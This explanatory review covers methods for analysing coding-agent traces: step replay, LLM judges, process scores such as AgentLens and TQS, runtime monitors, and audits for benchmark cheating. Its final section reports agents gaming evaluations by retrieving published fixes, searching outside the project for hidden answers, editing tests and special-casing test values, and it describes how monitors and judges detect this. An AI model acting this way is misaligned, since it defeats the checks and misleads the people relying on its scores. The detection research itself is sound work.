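Five continuations are too few to establish the effect of one replacement. In the email case, five of the ten continuations succeeded in total. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten succeed, and 26 of them give the replacement at least four. If the replacement made no difference, a result this favourable would therefore occur about 10% of the time. The same calculation for other results gives:

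| Successes after the replacement | Successes after the original action | Score | Probability if the replacement has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 | 2% |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | +60 | 1% |

Doubling the number of continuations makes the same score much more convincing. These probabilities also assume that the analyst tested only one step. An analyst who tests 40 steps and reports the highest score will often get a large one by chance.

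The email diagnosis has more support than its row in the table shows, because eight other models also rewrote the email at step 43, and 43 of the 45 continuations across all nine versions succeeded. Averages over many failures are also more reliable. Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs, and the best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. But none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

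A repair can succeed even if it is made after the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would rescue the run. Replay can confirm that both repairs work, but not which step should be called the cause. Step 5 probably matters more for improving the agent, but the damage can still be stopped at step 40.

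The method also works best on systematic failures. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that the agent could rarely rescue without help. When they tried to collect such failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced three candidates, and the agent succeeded without help in at least 60% of the replays of each. As agents improve, more of their remaining failures may be like these three, with no single step that reliably decides the outcome.

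### Early steps and shared blame

An analyst can also let the agent choose again at the same step, rather than choosing a replacement for it, and see how often the outcome changes. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that this can make a harmless early step appear to matter, because an agent restarted there also makes all its later decisions again.

Suppose the size-parsing agent puts `factor = 1` inside the loop at step 4, which breaks sizes such as "2K", and never notices. Suppose also that it would put the line in the right place in 70% of attempts. Restarting from any of steps 1 to 4 would then lead to a correct patch about 70% of the time, although only step 4 contains the mistake. Restarting from step 5 or 6 would not help, because the bad edit would already be in the file.

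Shah's solution is to look for the point of commitment, the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically detectable effect. In this example it is step 4. A weakness of this rule is that whether an effect is detectable depends on the number of continuations. If one restart in twenty from step 6 led the agent to try "2K" and correct its patch, ten continuations would probably be too few to detect the effect, but several hundred would be enough. The rule would then attribute the failure to step 6, even though choosing again there rarely rescues the run.

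Two steps can also share responsibility. Suppose a run fails because the agent makes a wrong edit and then skips a test that would have exposed it. Changing either step rescues the run, so testing them one at a time assigns the whole failure to each. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the two mistakes in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

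| Order | Contribution of the wrong edit | Contribution of the skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Edit first, then test | 0 | 1 |
| Test first, then edit | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first mistake does not cause a failure until the second occurs. Shah tried the method on an artificial three-step process in which two steps jointly caused failure. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to the third, for a total close to the exact answer of 0.91. Long traces require sampling because the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the run. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on artificial processes of this kind, where the true causes were known in advance.

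### Asking a language model for the decisive step

A much cheaper method is to give the trace to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read it and name the decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 failed runs from SWE-Bench Pro, which averaged about 120 steps. Three people searched each run for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, and the label was the step that at least two of them chose.

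Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, named exactly that step in 7% to 17% of the runs. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. On customer-service tasks, where runs averaged 29 steps, the same models scored between 42% and 53%.

Failed runs are hard to explain partly because they contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues annotated 50 failed runs from other benchmarks and found an average of 7.6 errors per run. Agents later repaired 62% of the errors that were not decisive, and another 7% remained but did no harm. A judge that picks the first visible mistake as the cause of failure will therefore often be wrong.

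The TRAJDEBUG method first collects possible errors and requires a quotation from the trace as evidence for each. It then checks whether the agent corrected the error and whether any effect lasted to the end of the run, and has a model choose among the remaining candidates. This raised exact accuracy on the coding runs to 24.4%, the highest of the methods tested, but the method was still wrong about three times in four.

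These scores partly reflect the difficulty of the labels. The annotators' kappa was 0.67 on the coding runs, compared with 0.91 on the customer-service runs. An answer one step away from the label gets no credit, and neither does a different step at which a correction would have worked. The annotators judged what would have happened after a correction, but nobody restarted the runs to check.

Canale and Soulis show that a judge can rank differently on agreement and on repair. In place of a human label, they used the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra ranked first of the 13 models by that standard but eighth at repairing the runs. An LLM judge is therefore more useful for proposing steps to test than for giving the final explanation, and 24% accuracy understates its value for that purpose.

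### Replay on coding tasks

Results from coding tasks are more limited. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replaced individual steps in failed attempts at short Python exercises, then ran the resulting programs. They count a step as responsible if any of three replacements leads to success, and they have no placebo. With an agent that recovers by itself 20% of the time, such a rule would blame a harmless step in almost half of cases:

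1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of the failed attempts. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3%, although it made larger changes. Someone who only wants working code may therefore do better to have the model rewrite the whole answer than to search for the faulty step. CausalFlow's results on its other three benchmarks are less direct because they rely on a model's prediction of each replacement's outcome rather than on running it.

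Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, applied replay to repairs in full repositories to train a better agent. Ordinary training of this kind gives every step in a run the same credit for the final result. They instead picked up to four steps per run where the model was uncertain, favouring edits and commands over reading. At each step, they restored the files, sampled a different action and let the agent finish once. They credited the original action if the original run passed and the new branch failed, and blamed it if the reverse happened.

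After the same training time on the same hardware, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified with this method and 36.7% with ordinary training. In a smaller experiment, the score was 36.2% when the branches were used to assign credit to steps, 34.4% when they were used only to find better runs to learn from, and 33.3% with no branches. The comparisons between branches therefore seem to contain information about which actions help.

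That information comes from averaging over many thousands of branches. A single branch with one continuation provides almost no evidence about its own step, because the agent might also have succeeded after the original action. In 12% of a sample of 20,000 branches, the alternative action was immediately invalid, making it a poor comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prove any individual step caused an outcome.

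Replay also takes a lot of compute. The branches took 133 of the 321 processor-hours that Li and colleagues used for training. When they artificially multiplied the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying by four, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared. Explaining one failure thoroughly can take far more compute than the original run. Testing every step of a 44-step run, with five continuations for the replacement and five for the placebo, takes 440 continuations. If each ends at step 44, as the original run did, together they contain as many steps as 225 complete runs. Testing only three steps proposed by an LLM judge takes 30 continuations.

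Restoring a coding environment is harder than restoring a simulated shop. The agent's commands may have installed packages, started programs or contacted websites, and a copy of the source files captures none of this. Li and colleagues fixed the version of every package and recorded web responses for replay. They also ran the tests on each reference patch three times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results, which removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. The inconsistencies often came from tests that depended on the time zone or on the order in which Python lists the members of a set. This check is weaker than Canale and Soulis's because it compares only the final test results, not the output of every step.

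The analyst also needs the same model and context that the agent had at the chosen step. Companies update or withdraw the models they host, so a replay months later may test a different agent. Some actions, such as sending a message or changing a live database, are impossible to undo. For coding agents, the practical approach is to run them in a container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and save its state before each edit. Without these saved states, the analyst can rerun the whole task but usually cannot return to the chosen step.

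## Scoring the process behind a passing patch

Replay takes too much compute to use on every run, and analysts mostly use it to explain failures. But successful runs differ too, and a process score is meant to measure how well the agent worked. AgentLens, the tool by Sahoo and colleagues, calculates one by comparing each run with other runs that passed the same task.

### A reference graph of passing runs

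AgentLens labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, then merges several passing runs into a graph called a prefix tree acceptor. Runs share a node for as long as their steps match, and the graph forks where they part. Two passing runs on the size-parsing bug might merge like this:

```
search for parse_size → open units.py ─┬→ run script → edit units.py → run script

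└→ edit units.py → run tests
```

Steps can match without being identical. Two edits share a node if they change the same function, or if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%. Two searches match if they share more than half of their combined words. Each path through the graph is one known way to solve the task.

AgentLens never includes a run in the reference it uses to score that run. Sahoo and colleagues required at least five passing runs per task, and 47 of their 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks had enough. The method therefore leaves out tasks that agents rarely solve, and it cannot score a run on a bug that no agent has repaired yet.

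### Four signals

AgentLens measures four things about each run:

- **Alignment** is the F1 between the run and the best-matching path. Recall is the share of the path's steps that the run matched in order, and precision is the share of the run's own steps that match the path. A run of eight steps, six of which match all six steps of a path, scores 86 out of 100.
- **Coverage** is the share of all the nodes in the graph that the run matched, in any order.
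- **Coherence** measures whether the run kept moving forward.
- **Timing** compares the mix of labels in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the reference. A run that tests early and explores late gets a low score.

The formula for coherence is:

coherence = (forward moves + confirmations) / (forward moves + confirmations + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

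A change from exploration to implementation, for example, is a forward move, and a change to orchestration is a confirmation. A blind retry repeats nearly the same action without finding out why it failed. A run with six forward moves, two backtracks and four blind retries among 12 transitions has a coherence of 6/8 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.5.

With every signal on a scale of 0 to 100, the combined score is:

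combined score = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing

Sahoo and colleagues chose these weights on a separate set of 278 runs, by searching for the combination that best distinguished passing runs from failing ones.

### The score that sets the tiers

AgentLens sorts passing runs into three tiers with a different score. It keeps alignment and coherence, but it measures coverage only on the best-matching path and drops timing. It adds stage completeness, the share of the reference's kinds of step that the run matched at least once, and workflow similarity, which compares the order of the labels. Every passing run also gets 10 points for passing. This is the calculation for one run:

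| Component | Value out of 100 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the best path | 30 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Coherence (0.4) | 40 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| Stage completeness (0.67) | 67 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| Workflow similarity (0.4) | 40 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| Alignment | 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Outcome (passed) | 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Total | | | 46.4 |

A passing run is "Ideal" if it scores at least 70 points, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" below 47, so this run is a Lucky Pass. With a coherence of 0.45, it would score 47.6 and be Solid. A single backtrack can change the label. For example, four forward moves and six backtracks give a coherence of 0.4, but with five backtracks the run would score 47.5.

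The cutoff of 47 is also hard to justify. On the combined score, 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs in the calibration set. This value matches the total in the table only by coincidence. Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up to 47 and applied it to the tier score, which has different components and includes the 10 points for passing. They describe the upper cutoff of 70 as a reporting convention. An analyst who uses the tiers should therefore also report the scores and how many runs lie within a point or two of a cutoff.

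### Lucky Passes in eight models

Of 1,136 passing OpenHands runs, 229 were Ideal (20.2%), 785 were Solid (69.1%) and 122 were Lucky Passes (10.7%). The models differed widely:

| Model | Pass rate | Mean tier score of passing runs | Lucky Passes among passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
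| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o ranks last by pass rate but third by tier score, while Claude Opus 4.6 drops from third to sixth. The order by tier score stays the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o doesn't rank higher just because it solved easier tasks, where a tidy run is more likely.

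A program sorts the Lucky Passes into five types, using signals such as the length of the run and its overlap with the reference:

| Type | Runs | What the program looks for | Mean steps | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps, no waste, no checks | 3 | 34,000 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Retries, loops or thrashing | 36 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Little overlap with the reference's edits | 12 | 162,000 |
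| Excessive exploration | 5 | A long, unfocused search | 50 | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | None of the above | 16 | 233,000 |

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, and GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration. In one of those, GPT-4.1 fixed a Django bug with a one-line change, and the tests passed at step 43. It then reread the same directories for another 57 steps, and the whole run used 2.6 million tokens. The patch was fine, but the extra steps would matter to someone paying for the agent.

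### What the Lucky label can get wrong

Sahoo and colleagues describe Lucky Passes as runs with regression cycles, blind retries, missing verification or steps in a disordered sequence. Their own figures fit this description poorly. Most kinds of waste were more common in Ideal runs:

| Waste | Ideal runs that contain it | Lucky Passes that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.0% |
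| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 15.6% |

The paper explains that Ideal runs are longer and more thorough, which gives them more chances to repeat something. Blind retries did waste more steps in Lucky Passes, 11.4 where they occurred compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs. The verification figures also conflict. The paper gives missing verification as a reason why 94.3% of Lucky Passes scored low, but 65 of the 122 contain at least one verification step. Perhaps the first figure also counts runs that skipped some of the checks in the reference.

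Low overlap with the reference lowers the score even when nothing went wrong. In a run on a Sphinx bug, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a reproduction script, confirmed the bug, fixed it and then ran several checks. The run scored 37 because its steps matched only 11.3% of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues class it as divergent but valid, a type that makes up 12.3% of all Lucky Passes. Excluding this type lowers the overall Lucky Pass rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

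The true share of valid alternatives could be higher, because the program assigns "divergent but valid" only when none of the other four types fits. It would probably classify a valid alternative with a few repeated steps as brute force, and might classify one whose edits differ from the reference as an incomplete implementation. Sahoo and colleagues say that incomplete implementations pass because the tests miss part of the problem, but they infer this from low overlap. Running extra tests on those 41 patches, as Wang, Pradel and Liu did for other agents, would show how many are incomplete.

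Some Lucky Passes may not be repairs at all. On a bug in the web library Requests, GPT-5.3-Codex took six steps, ending with the creation of a reproduction script, and never edited the source code. Sahoo and colleagues report a GPT-4.1 run on the same task that also made no edit. Both runs count as passes, so either the traces are missing an edit, the recorded outcomes are wrong, or the test can pass without a repair. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. Before interpreting a low score, an analyst should check that the trace contains the edits in the submitted patch.

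### The choice of reference and weights

AgentLens builds the reference from passing runs, so common behaviour becomes the standard. If most agents that solve a task skip the existing tests, skipping them lowers a run's score only slightly. The reference can also include poor runs, since 30 of the 47 tasks had at least one Lucky Pass that AgentLens could merge into it. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references from five randomly chosen runs by other models, the share of Lucky Passes fell from 10.7% to 8.3%. The share was 9.2% when they also left Lucky Passes out of the rebuilt references. The ranking of the models changed much less than these rates did.

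Sahoo and colleagues tested how well the combined score separates passing from failing runs. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. AgentLens had an AUROC of 0.766. It classified 72.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 62.6% for labelling every run a pass. A simpler method, which compares each run with individual passing runs and takes the best match, had a higher AUROC of 0.805.

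The merged graph can show where a run left the known paths, whereas the simpler method returns only a number. On an Astropy task, the graph forks at the eighth node into two groups of solutions. When a run edits a third file instead, AgentLens can identify that step.

It is unclear how much a high AUROC would support a process score. The benchmark already reports which runs passed, so a score is useful only if it adds information. Sahoo and colleagues tuned the weights to predict passing, so the test mainly confirms that the prediction carries over to new tasks. It does not show whether low-scoring passes are worse than high-scoring ones.

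### Whether a low score predicts worse code

A passing run's low score would matter most if it meant that the patch was more likely to be wrong or that the agent was more likely to fail next time. AgentLens's published results give little sign of a higher risk of failure. Across the 47 tasks, the share of runs that failed had no correlation with the average score of the runs that passed (r = 0.00). If a low score meant that the agent had nearly failed, tasks with many failures should have more low-scoring passes.

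The scores also differ more between models than between success and failure. Without the 10 points for passing, GPT-4.1's successful runs average 44.7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed runs average 57.7. Sahoo and colleagues recommend using the scores alongside tests and human judgement.

The released data allow a direct test without new runs, because they contain an average of almost five runs per model on each task. An analyst could check whether a model with a Lucky Pass on a task fails its other attempts at that task more often than a model with an Ideal run. To test code quality, the analyst could run tougher tests on Lucky and Ideal patches for the same task and compare how many of each fail.

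A study of code review comes closer to the question of code quality. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had agents review 339 patches from coding agents, with and without the traces. They compiled a list of 882 problems by comparing each patch with the benchmark's hidden reference solution, and counted how many the reviewers found:

| What the reviewer received | All listed problems found | Problems that explain a failed test |
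|---|---|---|
| Patch and project | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Also the agent's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Also the trace, first turned into a list of questions to check | 30.4% | 40.4% |

In one task, an agent working on the Python library cattrs added a new way of converting data and wrote that it would respect developers' custom conversion functions. The reviewer read this in the trace, tested it and found that the new code ignored those functions. A reviewer who saw only the patch could have missed the assumption.

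Traces can therefore help to find faults in code, although the comparison probably overstates how much. Reviewers without the trace also lacked the task description, which both the trace and the messages contain, so some of the gain may come from knowing what the agent was supposed to build. Supplying the full trace raised the share only to 25.9%, and slightly lowered it for patches by GPT-5.6 Sol. Luo and colleagues did not score the process, so we can't tell from their results whether the patches with the messiest traces had the most faults.

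### Choosing runs to train on

Developers often train a model on a stronger model's successful runs. The weaker model learns to imitate every step, so it could pick up a bad habit from a run that repeats the same command 20 times, even if the patch is correct. Sahoo and colleagues suggested using AgentLens to filter such data but did not test it. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a different score, TQS.

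TQS needs no reference runs. It combines seven measures, including whether the agent's thoughts match its actions, whether it works on fewer files as the run goes on, and whether it tries something different after an error. It also deducts points for repeated commands. Li and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on different sets of 1,024 passing runs, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

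| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest TQS, with the same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Chosen by an LLM judge | 28.4% |

The models rank in the order one would expect if process quality matters for training. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since training on the shortest runs worked no better than training on random ones, and the length-matched set kept most of the gain. But the gap between the highest-scoring and random sets is only 14 tasks out of 500, and each percentage has a standard error of about two points. Li and colleagues also trained each model only once, so a second training run might change the gaps. The 29-task difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring sets is more convincing.

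The LLM judge did slightly better than TQS but cost far more. Li and colleagues estimate that judging the 38,382 eligible runs cost about $2,750, compared with less than a dollar of computing to score all 258,134 runs in the collection with TQS. A developer could use TQS to discard the worst runs and the LLM judge to choose among the rest.

Software-engineering students compared pairs of passing runs on the same task without seeing the TQS scores, and agreed with the TQS ranking in 78.7% of the pairs they judged consistently. They judged the solution as well as the process, so their agreement is weak evidence that tidier runs also produce better patches. A high score does not establish that a patch is right, and Li and colleagues note that TQS does not check whether the patch addresses the root cause.

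Two other studies select training runs in related ways. In *ClawTrack* (2026), which covers agents that use tools for general tasks, training on the 5,000 runs with the best process scores beat training on 5,000 random successful runs at three model sizes, and the advantage grew with model size. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the reference patch to judge whether an agent's steps uncovered the evidence needed for the repair. Among the runs that did this well enough, it picks the shortest and keeps it only if the patch passes. Any route to the right evidence can earn credit under this rule, whereas AgentLens favours routes that other agents have taken.

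### Choosing a smaller test suite

Traces can also make it cheaper to test a new version of an agent. Running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks after every change is expensive, so developers often test on a random sample. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, use traces from earlier versions to choose a more representative one:

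1. They group the tasks by how many earlier runs passed.
2. They remove words that give away the result or the project, such as "passed", from the traces.
3. They convert each trace into a list of numbers, so that similar traces lie close together.
4. From each group, they take the tasks whose traces lie nearest the group's average, in proportion to the group's size.

The developer then runs the new version on the selected tasks and uses its pass rate as an estimate for the full set. These were the typical errors of that estimate with 10% of the tasks, in percentage points:

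| Selection method | New model, same scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Random within groups with the same number of past passes | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Nearest the average trace in each group | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from grouping the tasks by past results, which requires no traces. The traces add a little more, but they don't help when the scaffold changes and the sample contains 20% or 30% of the tasks. Ayyad and colleagues also report that, with samples of 5% and 10%, their method cuts the largest error by 38% to 46% compared with an unlucky random draw within the groups, but the reduction is only 4% to 11% compared with a typical draw.

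Running 10% of the tasks cut token use by about 90%, from 3.44 billion to 345 million over six runs. An error of four points is acceptable for catching an update that breaks the agent, but it is too large for detecting a two-point gain or loss. Before a release, the developer still needs to run the full benchmark, probably several times.

### Warning an agent during a run

A process measure might be most useful while the agent can still change course. AgentLens cannot do this on a new bug, because it needs earlier passing runs on the same one. The monitor that Liu and colleagues built on Graphectory needs only the steps taken so far and a few rules:

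| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | The agent submits a patch without checking it | Remove the step and name the skipped phase |
| Loop | The agent keeps repeating the same actions | Remove the step and ask for one decisive next action |
| Stagnation | The agent spends at least five steps looking around without an edit | Keep the step and advise the agent to focus on relevant code and run tests |

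The monitor keeps the agent's steps in the third case because they may still contain useful information and no single step is clearly at fault. The monitor needs no extra language model calls and takes less than 10 milliseconds.

These are the SWE-agent results, by model, for the 86 tasks with recurring problems:

| Model | Tasks | Solved without monitor | Solved with monitor | Mean steps without monitor | Mean steps with monitor |
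|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The total number of solved tasks rose from nine to about 19, but requiring an unmonitored agent to succeed in every problematic rerun inflates this gain. Suppose the monitor had no effect and every run had an independent 30% chance of success. Two unmonitored runs would both succeed 9% of the time, so the monitor would appear to raise the success rate from 9% to 30%. Repeated runs on the same task tend to agree more often than independent runs would, which makes the real bias smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain. Comparing the average success rate of single runs in both settings would remove the bias.

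The share of runs with loops fell from all of them to fewer than one in ten, partly because the monitor automatically deletes repeated steps. The shorter runs are better evidence that the agents changed course, especially for Devstral-Small, whose runs shrank by 60%. But if the step counts exclude deleted steps, they understate the work, because the model still had to generate those steps.

The rules could also hinder a stronger agent. Liu and colleagues did not test the monitor with Claude Sonnet 4, whose successful SWE-agent runs on medium tasks typically included at least six localisation steps in a row. The stagnation rule would interrupt many of those runs while the agent was gathering code it needed. Before switching on such a monitor, a developer can apply its rules to old traces and count how many successful runs they would have interrupted.

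## Auditing traces for shortcuts and rule-breaking

A passing run can have an orderly trace even if the agent copied the developers' fix instead of working out a repair. To find such runs, an analyst can audit the traces in five stages:

1. Define the behaviour, with examples of what counts and what does not.
2. Search every trace by rule for actions that could be part of it.
3. Let an LLM judge read the traces that the rules cannot settle.
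4. Have people check a sample of the runs that the judge flagged and a sample of those it did not.
5. Correct the score.

### Defining the behaviour

A shortcut makes a score misleading even if nobody prohibited it, but an agent breaks a rule only if its instructions contain one. Outside a benchmark, a developer who finds a published fix for a bug should normally use it, so an agent that does the same without being told not to has not necessarily misbehaved.

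| Shortcut | Sign in the trace | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the published fix | The agent reads a later version of the project | It was installing a package it needed |
| Looking for hidden tests | The agent searches outside the project's files | It was looking for a library |
| Special-casing the tests | The patch contains a value from a test | The bug report mentions that value |
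| Changing the tests | The agent edits an existing test | The repair made the test out of date |
| Recalling the fix | The agent writes that it remembers the developers' code | It knows the library well |

For example, an agent could make `parse_size` return 512 whenever the text is "512". The size-parsing test would pass, but `parse_size("300")` would still crash.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a shortcut, and the definition they choose can change the result completely. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) say an agent takes a shortcut if it reconstructs a repair from memory or lists the project's commits on every branch. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, treats both as honest work. Ludwig and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without network access on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. They report successful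 shortcuts in 34.0% of runs, nearly all of them from memory. Under Gui's definition, the figure would be close to zero.

An audit should count shortcut attempts and successes separately. The agent attempted a shortcut in 91.0% of the same runs, obtained something useful in 34.0%, and both obtained something useful and passed in 26.3%. These figures don't measure how often it needed the shortcut to pass.

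Some attempts to cheat cannot succeed. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes an audit by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. In that audit, several models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores the original tests before running them.

Other cases are hard to classify under any definition. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe an agent that had to write a graphics program. It found a similar program on another programmer's website and drew on it without copying it. They do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a key engineering skill.

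### Searching for an answer that is not there

Gui tested whether agents look for the answer even when it isn't available. Gui chose 20 tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later commits from the projects' histories, blocked network access and let the agents read the code but not change it. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted each task three times.

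Gui then looked for three kinds of behaviour in the traces, from least to most serious: looking for later commits by ordinary means, searching the version-control system's internal storage, and searching the computer outside the project. At least one of the eight models made an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. These are the results for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks:

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 10 |
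|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (baseline) | 1 |

Excluding the baseline, that is 43 of 80 model-task pairings, or 54%. But a pairing counts if any of its three runs contained an attempt, so the share of runs with an attempt could be between 18% and 54%.

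Some of these actions were probably ordinary work. One FFmpeg task was to fix a build failure, and every model inspected the installed packages, which Gui considers reasonable. If that task is excluded, the table shows no attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7 Code. The most serious category also includes listing the system's libraries, which an engineer might do for good reasons.

Other traces are much clearer. On a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote "It's a benchmark setup" and reasoned that the fix might still be somewhere in its copy of the project. It searched several places, found nothing and returned to its own plan.

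Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments where they can find the answer. That is plausible, but the study does not compare models with different training. The test environment also matters. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8, with web access and at its highest reasoning setting, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have this problem is therefore too broad.

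### How reliable LLM judges are

A rule can find a suspicious command, but understanding why the agent ran it usually requires reading the steps around it. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how CAISI uses LLM judges for this. Three models receive the trace, its score, the reference patch and a list of known shortcuts, with examples of what to include and exclude. Each model reports any shortcuts it finds, with a confidence score from 1 to 10, an explanation and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can check the verdict quickly. CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5.

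Cursor's judge, by contrast, was not given the run's pass/fail result, so the result could not influence its verdict. Access to the reference patch makes copying easier to recognise, so a sensible compromise would be to supply the patch but withhold the result.

Judges that work from a list of known shortcuts can miss new ones. Adams and colleagues therefore keep reviewing samples of runs, by hand and with language models, and found some of the shortcuts on their list this way.

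Ludwig and colleagues also took the majority verdict of three judges. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 400 of Qwen's runs, 100 in each of four settings. In two of the settings, the prompt told the agent to work out its own solution and not to look for or recall the developers' fix.

| Setting | Attempts found by people | Runs flagged by judges | Correct flags | Missed attempts | Agreement |
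|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, network on | 91 | 96 | 91 | 0 | 95% |
| Standard prompt, network off | 82 | 91 | 80 | 2 | 87% |
| Told to work independently, network on | 33 | 21 | 20 | 13 | 86% |
| Told to work independently, network off | 14 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 83% |

Judges can agree with human labels most of the time and still detect attempts poorly. Overall agreement was 87.8%, but in the last row the judges were right about only four of the 11 runs they flagged, and they missed ten of the 14 attempts that people found. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels 86% of the time in that row. The judges' chance-corrected agreement there (kappa) was only about 0.22.

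The human labels may also contain mistakes. The two annotators each labelled a different half of the tasks, so their agreement can't be measured. The sample also over-represents tasks whose labels differed between settings, which probably made it harder than average.

It is harder to decide whether an attempt succeeded than to spot the attempt. Agreement on success was 82.3% overall but fell to 70% with the standard prompt and no network, where a judge often has to decide whether the agent remembered the fix or worked it out.

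### When misconduct is rare

Even a much better judge produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 traces contain misconduct, and that the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No misconduct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. An analyst who counted all 670 as misconduct would report a rate more than three times the true one.

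If the judge's error rates are known, the analyst can estimate the true rate from the number of flags:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

= (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. If the analyst assumed 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.8%. Having people read all 670 flagged runs is safer when they can. A second judge with the same error rates would cut the false flags from 490 to about 25 and keep 162 of the real cases, but only if the two judges made independent mistakes, and the same ambiguous command may mislead both.

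Finding out what the judge missed takes more work. Only about one in 470 of the unflagged runs contains misconduct, so a random sample of 300 would more likely than not contain none. Even if the sample contained none, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean roughly 93 missed cases instead of 20.

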